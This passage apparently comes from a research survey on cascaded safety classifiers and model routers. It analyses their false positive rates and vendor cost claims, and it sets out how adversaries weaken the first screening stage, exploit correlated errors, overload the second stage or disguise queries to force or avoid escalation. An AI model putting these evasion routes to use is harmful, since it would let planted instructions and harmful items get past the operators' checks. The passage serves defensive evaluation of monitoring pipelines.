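The second stage removes nine tenths of the false positives and processes only a third of the traffic, but the pipeline misses more than twice as many harmful items.

An adversary can make this worse by concentrating on the first stage. If altered text reduces that stage's detection rate from 90% to 50%, even a perfect second stage can't raise the pipeline's rate above 50%. The two stages' errors may also stop being independent, since both stages read the adversary's text. If the second stage repeats every mistake of the first, it adds nothing. *Agentic Security* therefore recommends a second stage that uses a different provider's model, different evidence or a fixed rule that the adversary can't easily satisfy.

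*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) makes a related point about systems that check language models' use of outside tools for planted instructions. The most expensive stage sees only a small part of the traffic, which limits how much it can improve the result. Suppose 100 items reach that stage and 90 are malicious. Blocking all of them causes ten errors, so even a perfect classifier would avoid only ten. A classifier that misses 20% of malicious items and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones would make 18 or 19 errors. Operators therefore need to set that stage's cutoff for the items it actually receives.

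The operator also has to decide what happens to items when the second stage fails or doesn't respond. If they pass, an adversary who can overload the second stage can also use that to get items through, as with the flooded queues of human reviewers.

### What developers report about products

False positive rates for screening depend heavily on the subject. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. It also reports that the classifiers refused no significant amount of user traffic. Both can be true if few users ask advanced chemistry questions, but an average over all traffic would hide the effect on chemists.

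Larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates on chemistry questions at the same level of resistance to attack, so a larger classifier could be useful as a second stage. If a small classifier sent its doubtful cases to a larger one instead of refusing them, 1,000 GPQA-style questions would lead to about 260 extra checks, and the larger classifier could clear some of those questions. The chemistry figures come from the classifiers' own verdicts, so they don't show how much such a system would save or how many refusals would remain.

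Companies that sell automatic routing mostly advertise savings. Sun and colleagues cite a reported saving of up to 60% for the router in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which chooses between smaller models and GPT-5. They also cite Lemony.ai, whose Cascadeflow tool tries cheap models first. The company claims savings of up to 85% and says that up to 85% of prompts can use smaller or specialised models. Shafran and colleagues cite Martian's claim of savings of up to 98% and NotDiamond's claim of a tenfold saving.

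These are best cases for ordinary traffic, and they depend on what the customer would otherwise have paid. In tests on live services with the same 72 questions, NotDiamond sent 82% to the strong model and OpenRouter sent 4% to its more expensive models. Neither figure is an average for real customers. Forced escalation raises costs most for an operator that normally escalates few queries, which is why OpenRouter's costs could rise more than eightfold while Unify's rose by 70%.

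The account-level measures in these papers, such as per-user limits and routing by account tier, are untested proposals. Testing them would require records of how individual users' queries change over time, including users who open several accounts. The experiments used collections of separate questions, without user histories.

None of the three attack studies includes a case of someone outside research forcing or preventing escalation. Shafran and colleagues used live services, but submitted the altered queries themselves. Sun and colleagues ran their experiments outside production systems, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that deployed systems may behave differently. Real users might find simpler methods, such as making a question look harder than it is, just as blurring logos was enough for the makers of phishing pages. Operators would struggle to spot this in their records, because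 someone who adds unnecessary detail to get a better answer may look the same as someone with a complicated question.

The studies also had no human reviewers. A reviewer might immediately notice the odd text or the patterned frame and check the account's other queries. But a reviewer who sees only the weak model's answer might accept a plausible mistake, and a query that never escalates wouldn't reach a reviewer. To measure this, researchers would have to send altered queries through a complete pipeline and count how many reach a reviewer, how many the reviewer catches and how much other work is delayed.
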